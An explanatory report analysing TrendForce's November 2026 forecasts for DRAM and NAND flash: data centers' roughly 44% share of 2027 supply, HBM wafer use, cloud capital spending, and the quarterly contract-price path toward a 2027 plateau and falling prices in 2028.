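# TrendForce's November 2026 memory forecasts: data centers' share of supply and the path of prices in 2027 and 2028

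## Memory chips, how they are priced, and what TrendForce published in November 2026

TrendForce is a market research firm in Taiwan that tracks the price and production of memory chips, which store data in computers, phones and servers. In November 2026, about a year into a severe shortage of these chips, it published several forecasts for 2027 and 2028. It expects data centers to take nearly 44% of the world's DRAM and more than half of its NAND flash in 2027. It also expects DRAM prices to stop rising during 2027 and to fall in 2028, although the largest memory makers expect the shortage to last longer.

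### DRAM, NAND flash and HBM

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the fast working memory that a processor reads and writes while it runs a program. It stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep refreshing it, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash traps its charge behind an insulating layer and keeps data for years without power. It is much slower than DRAM but much cheaper per bit.

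An AI server needs both DRAM and NAND flash. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits closest to the AI processor. It is a stack of DRAM chips mounted beside the processor so that data can cross thousands of short connections at once, and it holds the AI model's parameters and intermediate results. The server also has ordinary central processors (CPUs), which prepare data and coordinate the work. These use conventional DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM. Most of it is DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers. Some is the low-power kind used in phones, which makers now also sell on server modules under the name SOCAMM. For storage, the server has enterprise SSDs, which are solid-state drives built from NAND flash. 박 (2026), in *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점*, attributes much of the recent growth in NAND flash demand to AI systems increasingly saving earlier calculations for reuse and looking things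 up in outside databases.

HBM and conventional DRAM share factory capacity. A bit of HBM uses considerably more silicon wafer than a bit of conventional DRAM, so a maker that moves production to HBM produces fewer bits in total. The financial advantage of doing so has shrunk. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* reports that in June HBM sold at nearly the same price as conventional DRAM, although it cost roughly three times more to make. Buyers negotiate the two separately, and TrendForce forecasts them separately. Its quarterly price forecast for 2027 covers only conventional DRAM.

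### Who makes memory, and why new capacity takes years

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM. The two Korean companies had roughly 70% of the market in late 2025, according to a Korean newspaper cited in TrendForce's *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (2025). CXMT of China, a smaller DRAM maker, is gaining share as it moves to more advanced production processes. The three leaders also make NAND flash, where they compete with two specialists, Kioxia and SanDisk, and another Chinese company, YMTC. The revenue figures below are TrendForce's for the third quarter of 2026, as 박 reported them.

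| Company | Country | Main memory products | NAND flash revenue, 3Q26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | DRAM, HBM, NAND flash | $28.0 billion |
| SK hynix (with its subsidiary Solidigm) | South Korea | DRAM, HBM, NAND flash | $17.7 billion |
| Kioxia | Japan | NAND flash | $15.0 billion |
| Micron | United States | DRAM, HBM, NAND flash | $14.5 billion |
| SanDisk | United States | NAND flash | $11.0 billion |
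| YMTC | China | NAND flash | outside the top five |
| CXMT | China | DRAM | none |

YMTC's rank depends on whether one counts shipments or revenue. 권 (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, reported that Counterpoint, another research firm, ranked YMTC third in the world by NAND flash shipments in the second quarter, with 14%. Differences in quarter and research firm may explain some of the gap, but a company that sells cheaper products will also have a smaller share of revenue than of shipments. The distinction between bits and revenue also matters for TrendForce's 44% estimate.

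New factories are slow to add supply because a maker has to put up the building, install and tune the equipment and secure materials, and each wafer then spends months in production. According to TrendForce's timetable in DRAMeXchange's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (July 2026), several makers plan to open new DRAM capacity in 2027, but meaningful production will start only in the second half of that year, and substantial output will arrive in 2028. Until then, makers can get more bits from existing plants by shrinking the circuits on each chip and switching production lines between products less often. NAND flash makers have more room to do this because they can also stack more layers of memory cells on a chip and store four bits in each cell instead of three.

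Memory makers have also been slow to expand output. Earlier booms ended when new factories opened together and prices collapsed, and IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) attributes part of the present shortage to producers who remember this and deliberately hold output back. Their budgets are consistent with that explanation. In November 2025, with prices already climbing fast, TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025) projected that capital spending on DRAM would grow by only about 14%, from $53.7 billion in 2025 to $61.3 billion in 2026. TrendForce expected this spending to add little output because most of the increase was going into better processes and HBM.

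### Contract prices, spot prices and long-term agreements

Memory makers sell most of their memory at contract prices, which they negotiate with cloud companies, PC makers and phone makers, usually for a month or a quarter at a time. When TrendForce forecasts that DRAM prices will rise by 5–10% in a quarter, it means the average contract price will be 5–10% higher than in the quarter before. The negotiations also set quantities. In late 2025 memory makers supplied their server customers first and held PC makers' allocations flat or cut them, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2025* (2025). Some PC makers then turned to module makers, which buy chips and assemble them into memory sticks.

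The spot price is what traders and smaller buyers pay for chips available immediately. The spot market is small, and its prices change daily and often turn before contract prices do. On 27 November, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip averaged $60.33, down 0.71% from the previous session, and an 8-gigabit chip of the older DDR4 type averaged $42.71, down 0.95%. On 23 November, 512 gigabits of NAND flash averaged $13.79, down 3.18%. 권 reported these quotes from DRAMeXchange. Per gigabit, DDR5 cost $3.77, DDR4 $5.34 and NAND flash less than three cents, which made DDR5 about 140 times as expensive as flash. DDR4 cost more than its successor probably because makers have been moving production away from it faster than its users have been switching.

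Retail prices differ from both contract and spot prices. Pritchard (2026) found in *RAM Prices in 2027* that a 32-gigabyte kit of DDR5 averaged about $675 in the United States at the end of November and was still rising in price. Such a kit needs the equivalent of sixteen 16-gigabit chips, which would have cost $965 at that week's spot price. The kits presumably cost less because sellers were still using chips that they or their suppliers had bought earlier or under contract. Retail and contract prices can also move differently for a while. In spring 2026, kit prices fell in the United States, Europe and China while contract prices held steady. TrendForce judged the drop to be a short-term adjustment among consumers, according to PC Gamer. A change in retail prices is therefore weak evidence for or against the November forecasts, which concern contract prices.

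Under a long-term agreement, a buyer and a maker commit to volumes, and sometimes to price terms, for a year or more. These agreements have spread quickly during the shortage. SK hynix told investors in October that its DRAM and HBM output was effectively sold out through 2029, though that includes volumes still under negotiation. The company said it had secured agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. According to TrendForce, most NAND flash makers have committed half of their 2027 capacity under such agreements.

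The agreements' effect on prices is less clear. TechInsights thinks they could dampen memory's notorious price swings. But they may enlarge the swings for buyers without one, since less supply remains for those buyers. In September, in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, Han (2026) expected the imbalance between supply and demand to worsen in 2027 as makers signed more agreements. An agreement that fixes volumes but leaves the price open also does not stop the price from falling, so prices could fall even for supply that is "sold out through 2029."

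### TrendForce and its data

TrendForce collects prices, order plans and production schedules from memory makers and their customers, and sells what it learns. It also covers other parts of the electronics industry, such as display panels and contract chipmaking. It distributes its memory data largely through DRAMeXchange, a service that publishes spot prices and covers capital spending and factory capacity. Customers can buy contract price reports, market bulletins and data sheets. One five-page study, *AI Reshapes Memory*, costs $2,000.

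Everyone else gets press releases, which usually contain the headline numbers and a few paragraphs of reasons, but not the survey responses or the model behind the numbers. Outsiders can test the reasoning and later compare the forecast with what happened, but they cannot recompute the forecast.

The company's website also carries TrendForce News, which summarizes reporting from other outlets and operates independently of the research team. TrendForce News published the December 2025 article on a price rally that might run past 2028. The article relayed a Korean newspaper's account of what Samsung and SK hynix had told investment banks, so it is not evidence that TrendForce's analysts once held that view and later changed it.

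### How the shortage arose

The shortage took hold in late 2025, when orders for AI servers outran production. Cloud companies had displaced device makers as the leading buyers and were less sensitive to price, which allowed memory makers to impose record increases, according to I-Connect007's *AI-Fueled Supercycle Propels Memory Market Revenue*. I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak* reports that DRAM prices rose by 53–58% in the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with a quarterly peak of around 35% in earlier booms, and that TrendForce forecast a further rise of more than 60% for the first quarter of 2026. During 2026 demand spread from HBM to ordinary server memory, although many in the industry had expected new factories and weak consumer demand to ease the shortage. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, rely heavily on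 CPUs to coordinate the work, and TechInsights describes servers moving from about one CPU for every four AI processors toward equal numbers. TrendForce (2026) described in May how each added CPU needs conventional DRAM while HBM takes up wafers that could have supplied it. By the third quarter of 2026, worldwide DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier on only about 4% more shipments, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, which implies that the average price had multiplied by about four and a half. Gartner (2026) forecast combined DRAM and NAND flash revenue of $837 billion in 2026, up from $220 billion in 2025.

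### The November statements

TrendForce made three of its November statements within ten days, and news reports have tended to conflate them. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* covered the first, a presentation in Seoul. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reported the second, on revenue, the day it came out. Three days later, the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) repeated the revenue forecasts in *机构：预估2027年存储器产值增速放缓* (2026), so the later date does not mark a new forecast. By then Yicai had also reported the third statement, in *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). Morales's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (2026) brought the forecast of falling prices in 2028 to many English-language readers on 28 November.

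- **18 November:** at a roadshow in Seoul, TrendForce forecast quarterly DRAM price rises that shrink to 0–5% by the second half of 2027.
- **25 November:** it lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts to $1.153 trillion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for NAND flash, after some cloud companies cut orders.
- **27 November:** it set out a base scenario and a pessimistic one for DRAM contract prices, with prices falling in 2028 even in the base scenario.
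- **During November:** it estimated that data centers will take nearly 44% of DRAM and over half of NAND flash in 2027.

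## What it means that data centers take 44% of DRAM

TrendForce forecasts that data centers will take nearly 44% of DRAM and over half of NAND flash in 2027. It is unclear whether these are shares of bits or of money, whether the DRAM figure includes HBM, and whether it covers all data centers or only those that run AI. The shares for 2025 and 2026 on the same basis are also unclear, as is the day in November when TrendForce gave the figures. These details matter because several other estimates, including one from TrendForce itself, put data centers' share of DRAM well above 44%.

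Data centers' half of NAND flash supply overlaps with the half of 2027 capacity that most flash makers have committed under long-term agreements. The two differ because a phone maker can sign such an agreement and a cloud company can buy without one.

### What the 44% probably counts

The 44% figure most naturally means that data centers will receive 44% of all the DRAM bits that makers ship in 2027. But TrendForce's August estimate for 2026 was higher. It estimated that HBM and RDIMMs, the memory modules that most servers use, would account for 51% of that year's DRAM bit supply, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). It also expected the combined supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by 27% in 2027.

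These numbers are inconsistent with a 44% share if both are measured on the same basis. Suppose makers ship 100 units of DRAM in 2026, 51 to servers and 49 to everyone else. In 2027 servers get 27% more, or about 65 units. For that to be 44% of the total, the total would have to be about 147 units, leaving 82 for phones, PCs and everything else, 68% more than the year before. Yet in July TrendForce expected DRAM supply to stay tight in 2027 and phone and notebook shipments to fall again, according to DRAMeXchange.

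TrendForce could have lowered its estimate between August and November, but probably not by that much. It lowered its revenue forecasts after some cloud companies cut orders, but it expected other cloud companies to take up the DRAM quickly, according to IT之家. More likely, the 44% covers less than the 51% does. It may leave out HBM. If total DRAM supply grew by 20% in 2027, server DRAM and HBM together would make up 54% of it, and if HBM were 10% of all bits, server DRAM without HBM would make up 44%. The 20% and 10% are assumptions chosen to show that this reading is possible. The estimate may also cover only AI servers, or only cloud companies' servers, leaving out those that banks, governments and other organizations run for themselves.

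Reading the 44% as a share of spending does not solve the problem. If data centers took 54% of the bits but accounted for only 44% of the spending, they would be paying about a third less per bit than other buyers. That is hard to believe when memory makers are moving capacity to data centers for the higher profits, as DIGITIMES's *DRAM連漲10個月 2027年伺服器需求佔比衝6成以上* (2026) describes.

According to the same DIGITIMES report, which draws on the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, servers will account for more than 60% of DRAM demand in 2027. This would match TrendForce's August figures if total DRAM supply grew by less than 8%. In July, *AI Could Wipe Out Budget Smartphones In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) reported a forecast that AI hardware would take more than 60% of DRAM supply in 2027. Taken literally, that is a stronger claim, because many servers do no AI work.

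A widely circulated claim is that data centers will consume an even higher share, up to 70% of the memory chips produced in 2026. Digital Today took this figure from Gigazine, which took it from Tom's Hardware. It deserves little weight, since "up to" allows for any smaller share and "memory" combines DRAM with NAND flash. Still, the August estimate and the Nikkei figure both suggest that data centers as a whole, including their HBM, will take more than half of DRAM bits in 2027. Until TrendForce defines the 44%, it is best treated as a narrower measure.

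### Shares of bits, spending and wafers

Articles about the shortage use at least four kinds of share, often without saying which.

| Share | Part | Whole |
|---|---|---|
| Bit share | Bits that data centers receive | All the bits that memory makers ship |
| Spending share | What data centers pay for memory | What all buyers pay for memory |
| Wafer share | Wafers that go into data center memory | All the wafers that memory makers process |
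| Memory's share of capital spending | What cloud companies pay for memory | Everything cloud companies invest in, including processors, buildings and power equipment |

Data centers' share of DRAM bits can differ from their share of DRAM spending. In an invented example, makers sell 100 units of DRAM, 44 to data centers at $1.50 each and 56 to other buyers at $1 each. Data centers spend $66 and the others spend $56, so data centers account for 54% of the $122 total. A news story could correctly report their share as either 44% or 54%.

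In a 2024 forecast reported by TechPowerUp, TrendForce expected HBM to contribute 5% of that year's DRAM bits and 20% of DRAM revenue. This implies that a bit of HBM would sell for almost five times as much as a bit of other DRAM. In the second quarter of 2025, TrendForce found that HBM3e, then the leading version, still cost more than four times as much as DDR5.

HBM's premium over conventional DRAM had almost disappeared by June 2026 because conventional DRAM had become so expensive. TrendForce expects the premium to return. In August, according to Evertiq, TrendForce forecast that HBM contract prices would rise by 70–140% in 2027. It also expected the price of HBM4, the newest version, to stay flat in the second half of 2026 while server DDR5 rose by 16–27%. If HBM and DDR5 cost the same in June and DDR5 then stayed at its late 2026 price, HBM would cost roughly 1.3 to 2.1 times as much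 as DDR5 in 2027.

But most of the DRAM in data centers is not HBM, so an average premium of 1.5 is probably too high. If a quarter of the bits data centers bought were HBM at twice the ordinary price, and the rest were at the ordinary price, their average premium would be 1.25. Their 44% share of bits would then be about 50% of spending.

Data centers' share is different again when measured in units. TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) attributes most memory revenue to AI components, even though their unit volume is low. Each HBM unit contains many DRAM chips, so a low share of units may still be a considerable share of bits.

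### Why HBM uses more of each wafer

Memory makers cut chips from silicon wafers, and a factory can process only so many wafers a month. A wafer yields fewer usable bits as HBM than as ordinary DRAM. Thousands of vertical connections run through every chip in an HBM stack and take up area that could otherwise hold memory cells. The circuits that move data in and out also need more room. Stacking adds further losses, because one faulty chip or bad joint can ruin a stack of eight, twelve or sixteen chips.

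In December 2025, TrendForce (2025) cited an estimate from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that a gigabyte of HBM uses four times as much manufacturing capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. The estimated ratio for GDDR7, a fast memory for graphics cards and some AI processors, is 1.7.

In the invented market of 100 units, suppose 10 of the data centers' 44 units are HBM. If each unit of HBM uses as much capacity as four units of standard DRAM, those 10 use as much as 40 units of standard DRAM. Adding the data centers' other 34 units brings their total to 74, compared with 56 for everyone else. So data centers receive 44% of the bits but use 57% of the wafers. If they ordered five more units of HBM, makers would have to give up 20 units of standard DRAM.

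This also means that a share of capacity can be much larger than the share of memory it produces. The Commercial Times estimate put worldwide DRAM capacity for 2026 at 40 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and AI's share at nearly 20%, or about 8 exabytes, after weighting for the extra capacity that AI memory needs. If all of that capacity went into HBM, makers would get 2 exabytes of HBM, or 6% of the DRAM they shipped. The estimate seems to include only memory made specially for AI, not ordinary server modules, which would explain why it is so far below TrendForce's 51% for the same year.

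HBM's share of wafers also depends on which wafers are counted. In a May 2024 headline listed in I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, TrendForce projected that HBM3e would make up 35% of wafer input for advanced processes by the end of that year. That figure covers only the newer production processes. If HBM made up 5% of all DRAM bits and needed four times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, it would have used about 17% of all DRAM wafers in 2024.

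### Memory in cloud companies' capital spending

Capital spending is what a company pays for assets that last several years, which for cloud companies are mostly servers and the buildings and power equipment around them. According to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026), DRAM and NAND flash together will account for 47% of major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce expected total capital spending by these companies to grow 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. Evertiq's account of the estimate does not name the companies or give dollar amounts.

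The 68% is a share of these companies' budgets, while the 44% is a share of DRAM supply, so the two figures do not conflict. Similarly, a city's hospitals could spend 68% of their budgets on staff while employing a small fraction of the city's workers.

Prices account for much of the increase. TrendForce put server DRAM contract price rises at 64% in the second half of 2025 and about 270% in 2026, which together bring prices to about six times their starting level. Enterprise SSD prices rose around 35% and then a projected 235% over the same periods, to about four and a half times their starting level. Some long-term agreements signed since the second quarter of 2026 include price ceilings, which could limit further increases.

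Memory's shares of cloud companies' spending in 2026 and 2027 are hard to reconcile with the growth in that spending. A company that spent $100 in 2025 would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. Memory would account for $93 in 2026 and $202 in 2027, leaving $105 and then $95 for everything else, including AI processors, a fall of about 9%. But in July TrendForce expected worldwide server shipments to grow even faster in 2027 than the 17% it recorded for 2026. If cloud companies' own purchases grew by 17%, their spending per server on everything except memory would have to fall by more than a fifth. That would be surprising, particularly since TrendForce thought Nvidia and other chip suppliers would have more justification for raising their own prices when memory was expensive.

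So memory will probably take less than 68%. TrendForce described two ways cloud companies might respond to the cost. They could raise their budgets further to keep buying as many AI chips as planned, or put less memory in each system. Either would reduce memory's share.

In June, Gavin Baker, who runs the hedge fund Atreides Management, expected DRAM to take 30–40% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, according to TechNews' *SpaceX 投資明星：DRAM 將狂吸資料中心 3-4 成支出* (2026). TrendForce's figure of 68% is higher partly because it also includes NAND flash. If DRAM were about 70% of what these companies spend on memory, TrendForce's figure would imply 48% for DRAM alone, still well above Baker's range.

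### Do the August and November estimates fit together?

TrendForce forecasts 2027 revenue of $1,153 billion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for NAND flash. If data centers paid the same price per bit as everyone else, their 44% of DRAM would cost about $507 billion and their half of NAND flash about $210 billion, for a total of about $717 billion.

If $717 billion is 68% of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, their total capital spending that year would be about $1,054 billion. TrendForce's growth rates would then put the total at $703 billion in 2026 and $355 billion in 2025. These amounts are of the right order of magnitude for the largest cloud companies, but this is a loose check because the required spending varies greatly with the assumptions.

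| Assumption | Data centers' memory spending, 2027 | Capital spending of which this is 68%, 2027 | Implied capital spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% of DRAM bits at the average price | $717 billion | $1,054 billion | $355 billion |
| 44% of DRAM bits at 1.5 times the price others pay | $833 billion | $1,226 billion | $413 billion |
| 60% of DRAM bits at the average price | $901 billion | $1,326 billion | $446 billion |
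| Gartner's 2027 memory total, with the same overall share as in the first row | $490 billion | $721 billion | $243 billion |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the size of the market. In August Gartner forecast 2027 memory revenue of $1,075.5 billion, about a third less than the sum of TrendForce's two November forecasts. In all four rows, data centers account for exactly half of NAND flash revenue or its equivalent, although TrendForce expects them to take more than half of the chips.

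Even with the right totals, the two amounts could differ. Neoclouds, which are younger companies that mainly rent out AI processors, also buy memory for data centers, as do banks and universities. Their purchases would make data centers' memory spending larger than that of the major cloud companies. But cloud companies may pay more for memory than memory makers receive for it. Nvidia buys HBM and resells it as part of an AI processor, and server makers likewise add a margin to the memory they install. Whether those margins count as memory spending depends on TrendForce's method.

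Timing is also a problem. A chip that Samsung sells in late 2027 may go into a server that a cloud company pays for in 2028. TrendForce made the capital spending estimate in August, before it lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts. If cloud companies keep their budgets but memory turns out cheaper than TrendForce expected in August, the 68% is out of date even if the method was sound.

### What is left for phones, PCs and cars

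If data centers take 44% of DRAM, 56% remains for phones, PCs, cars, game consoles, televisions and industrial equipment. If the 44% excludes HBM, and HBM is another tenth of all bits, only 46% remains. If the Nikkei figure is right, less than 40% remains. Less than half of NAND flash remains for these devices. TrendForce's July outlook does not give separate shares for each type of device, but phones and PCs are by far the largest of these markets, and cars use a small part of the total.

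The available evidence is about device sales rather than memory. Wang's *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (2026) reported a steep fall in shipments of phones' main processors. In *Rising Costs Threaten Notebook Demand in 2027* (2026), TrendForce projects that notebook shipments will decline by a low-single-digit percentage in 2027, and that notebook makers' main problem will shift from getting parts to finding customers who will pay the higher prices. There is less evidence on cars. In August, Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026) described them as "potentially next" for price rises, after laptops and phones.

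Shipments also understate the change in memory demand, since makers can put less memory in each device. 권 (2026) reported in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* that TrendForce expects PC and phone makers to reduce NAND flash per device to avoid some price increases. If notebook shipments fell 3% and each notebook had 10% less storage, flash demand from notebooks would fall by about 13%.

Buyers with the lowest priority may lose far more of their supply than average. The chief executive of Apacer, a Taiwanese memory module maker, said that DRAM supply to module makers could drop by more than 70% in 2027 (Uko, 2026, *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*). Apacer had stockpiled $383 million of memory and raised another $124 million to secure supply, so it had a commercial interest in the shortage continuing. Even if the forecast is right, supply for PCs and phones overall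 could fall much less, because large manufacturers buy most of their memory directly from DRAM makers.

Data centers' share of DRAM can rise because AI demand is strong or because consumer demand is weak, and the share alone isn't enough to tell which. Suppose data centers buy 40 of 100 units in one year. Their share rises to 44% the next year if they buy 18% more while everyone else buys the same amount, or if they buy the same amount while everyone else buys 15% less.

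DRAM prices soared in 2026 while consumer shipments shrank, which suggests that data centers outbid other buyers. If consumers had simply lost interest in new phones and PCs, memory makers would have had chips to spare and prices would have fallen. IDC (2025) reported in December that the major makers had moved production from consumer memory to HBM and high-capacity DDR5 for data centers, and thought the shift might be permanent. Much of the consumer decline in DRAM is therefore an effect of AI demand.

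TrendForce expects a surplus of NAND flash and falling prices in 2027. Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders for enterprise SSDs by more than North American ones have added, according to 권. Data centers could still take "over half" of NAND flash while buying less of it than the year before. If they started with half the market and bought 5% less while consumer device makers bought 15% less, their share would rise to 53%.

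## What a price plateau in 2027 means

TrendForce expects DRAM prices, unlike those of NAND flash, to keep rising in 2027, but by less each quarter, and perhaps to plateau in the second half of the year. The average contract price would then hardly change from one quarter to the next, and DRAM would stay at its highest price ever.

### Slower rises, flat prices, falling prices and cheap memory

Headlines about the forecasts often merge four different situations.

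| Situation | Change from the quarter before | Price level |
|---|---|---|
| Slower rises | Above zero, but smaller than the previous rise | A new high every quarter |
| Plateau | Close to zero | Stays near its high |
| Falling prices | Below zero | Below the high, but possibly far above 2025 |
| Cheap memory | Any | Low compared with past prices or with what buyers can afford |

Prices can fall for years without memory becoming cheap. Counterpoint's figures in TechRadar imply that DRAM cost about four and a half times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. If prices then followed the midpoints of TrendForce's forecasts and went flat in mid-2027, they would settle at almost six times their level in the third quarter of 2025. Returning to that level would take a fall of about 83%, or more than four years of 10% quarterly declines. The multiple would be smaller if measured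 from the end of 2025, because prices had already risen steeply by then. The estimate is rough, since it combines two firms' data and Counterpoint's figures include HBM. But it supports the advice in TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?* that readers should temper their expectations.

### TrendForce's quarterly path

The table sets the fourth-quarter 2026 price at 100 and applies the rises that TrendForce forecast in Seoul, as EconoTimes reported them, one after another. The last column uses the midpoints for the first half of 2027 and then holds the price flat.

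| Quarter | Forecast rise | All at the low end | All at the midpoint | All at the high end | Flat second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4Q26 | 10–15% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1Q27 | 5–10% | 105.0 | 107.5 | 110.0 | 107.5 |
| 2Q27 | 3–8% | 108.2 | 113.4 | 118.8 | 113.4 |
| 3Q27 | 0–5% | 108.2 | 116.2 | 124.7 | 113.4 |
| 4Q27 | 0–5% | 108.2 | 119.2 | 131.0 | 113.4 |

By the end of 2027, conventional DRAM would cost about 19% more than at the end of 2026, with a range from 8% to 31%. Prices would reach either extreme only if all four quarters of 2027 landed at the same end of their ranges. This could happen if a single cause, such as a slowdown in data center construction, pushed every quarter in the same direction.

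On 27 November, according to 第一财经, TrendForce expected price increases to shrink each quarter and said prices might go flat in the second half of 2027. This fits the Seoul forecast, whose range for those two quarters starts at zero, but the new wording emphasized the bottom of that range more. If prices go flat, they will end 2027 about 5% lower than if they had followed the midpoints of the Seoul forecast.

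TrendForce also has a pessimistic scenario that falls outside the Seoul ranges. In that scenario, contract prices start to fall in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), a Japanese phone news site's account of the November statements.

The biggest slowdown in price increases happened before the end of 2026, although EconoTimes described that period as the steepest part of the path. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast a rise of 58–63% for the second quarter. Its *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast 13–18% for the third. The step from 10–15% down to 5–10% is small by comparison.

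Some of the slowdown is due to the higher starting price, which TrendForce called a high base effect. A 5.5% rise in the second quarter of 2027 would add as many dollars per bit as a 12% rise would have in early 2026.

### Why the 2027 average rises by more than 40%

Even if prices were flat in the second half of 2027, the year's average would be far above the 2026 average. Most of the increase would come from rises that had already happened by the end of 2026, which is known as a carry-over effect.

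Prices for the earlier quarters of 2026 can be calculated on the same index from that year's forecasts. The midpoint forecast for the fourth quarter is a 12.5% rise, so dividing that quarter's index of 100 by 1.125 gives the third-quarter price. Repeating this step with each earlier quarter's midpoint rise gives the prices back to the first quarter.

| Quarter | Forecast rise | Midpoint | Index (4Q26 = 100) |
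|---|---|---|---|
| 1Q26 | not needed | not needed | 48.0 |
| 2Q26 | 58–63% | 60.5% | 77.0 |
| 3Q26 | 13–18% | 15.5% | 88.9 |
| 4Q26 | 10–15% | 12.5% | 100 |
| 2026 average | | | 78.4 |

The average for 2027 is 114.1 on the midpoint path and 111.9 with a flat second half, which are 45% and 43% above the 2026 average. If prices stayed at their fourth-quarter 2026 level, the 2027 average would still be 27% higher than the 2026 average. Prices would have to fall by about 9.5% in every quarter of 2027 to bring the year's average down to that of 2026.

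A phone maker that bought the same amount of DRAM every quarter would thus pay over 40% more in 2027 than in 2026, even though the price would rise only 13–19% from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027. On the midpoint path, the price in the first quarter of 2027 is 124% higher than a year earlier, but the year-over-year increase shrinks to 19% by the fourth quarter.

The carry-over effect also explains how optimistic and cautious forecasts can agree. Edaily's *반도체 가격 떨어져도 계약가 올랐다…비관론 정점* (2026) reported an analyst's forecast that Samsung's and SK hynix's average DRAM prices would rise by 40% in 2027, which the analyst cited as evidence that investors had become too pessimistic. TrendForce's path gives a slightly larger rise even if prices stay flat in the second half of the year.

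These calculations use the midpoints of forecasts, not the prices buyers paid. The carry-over alone would be 24% if every 2026 forecast were at its low end and 31% if every one were at its high end. The averages count each quarter equally, so if makers shipped more bits late in 2026, when prices were higher, the average price paid that year was higher than calculated here and the rise into 2027 is smaller. The index also leaves out HBM.

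### Why rises can slow during a shortage

TrendForce expects DRAM prices to plateau in 2027 even though it expects DRAM to stay in short supply throughout the year. The plateau therefore can't be explained by supply catching up with demand, which is often why price rises slow.

Long-term agreements partly explain the forecast plateau. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…4분기 가격 상승폭 둔화 전망* (심, 2026) reported that price ceilings in these agreements would slow price rises in the fourth quarter of 2026. According to *高盛存储专家会* (许, 2026), a TrendForce analyst told an investor seminar in October that the agreements' coverage was 60–70%. The analyst expected this to moderate price rises in 2027, although buyers who wanted more than their agreed volumes might still have to pay more.

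Suppose 65% of DRAM is under agreements whose prices have reached their ceilings, and the price of the other 35% rises by 10% in one quarter. If both started at the same price, the average price rises by 3.5%. That is within TrendForce's range for the second half of 2027, and journalists might well call it a plateau, but buyers without an agreement would still be paying 10% more.

Buyers are also reaching the limit of what they can pay. In July TrendForce judged that PC and phone makers were close to that limit, and in November it thought they had little room to absorb further increases, according to すまほん!!. Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026), drawing on Nikkei, reported that DRAM prices had hit a record for the tenth month in a row and that some companies, including Chinese ones, had begun to postpone purchases. Companies that postpone purchases because of price may still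 want the memory, so demand could return if prices eased.

Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, found in October that price growth had slowed sharply while the shortage was getting worse. Han's industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. This probably refers to the supply left for low-priority customers. It can hardly refer to total output, since TrendForce expects makers to produce many more bits from 2026 to 2028.

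### HBM follows its own contracts

*내년 HBM4 가격 두 배 전망⋯범용 D램·낸드는 고점* (권, 2026) explains that memory makers renegotiate conventional DRAM prices every quarter but usually set HBM prices once a year. When conventional DRAM prices soared in 2026, HBM prices could not rise right away, and conventional DRAM became the more profitable product. The 2027 contracts let HBM prices catch up just as TrendForce expects conventional DRAM prices to level off.

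TrendForce forecast in Seoul that HBM4 would cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. A stack of HBM4 commonly holds 36 gigabytes, or 288 gigabits, so it would cost between $864 and $1,584. The investment firm Bernstein estimated $4 to $5 per gigabit, which is within TrendForce's range.

The range is wide partly because each supplier and customer negotiates its own price. The price per bit also depends on the height of the stack. Every stack sits on a base die, a chip that manages the flow of data in and out, and an eight-layer stack spreads the cost of that chip over fewer bits than a twelve-layer one. In September, TrendForce expected eight-layer HBM to cost 10–20% more per bit, according to *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026). By the October seminar, its estimate for HBM4 was 5–10%. Some designers of AI processors are considering eight layers anyway, because a smaller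 stack costs less in total and lets them build more processors from the same supply of HBM.

TrendForce also forecasts a blended price, which is the average over all generations of HBM. It expected this price to rise by 121% in 2027, and in October by 122%, to $3.70 per gigabit. That implies an average of about $1.67 in 2026. (许's article also gives the $3.70 as a price per gigabyte. That must be a slip, because HBM would then cost a small fraction of what DDR5 does.)

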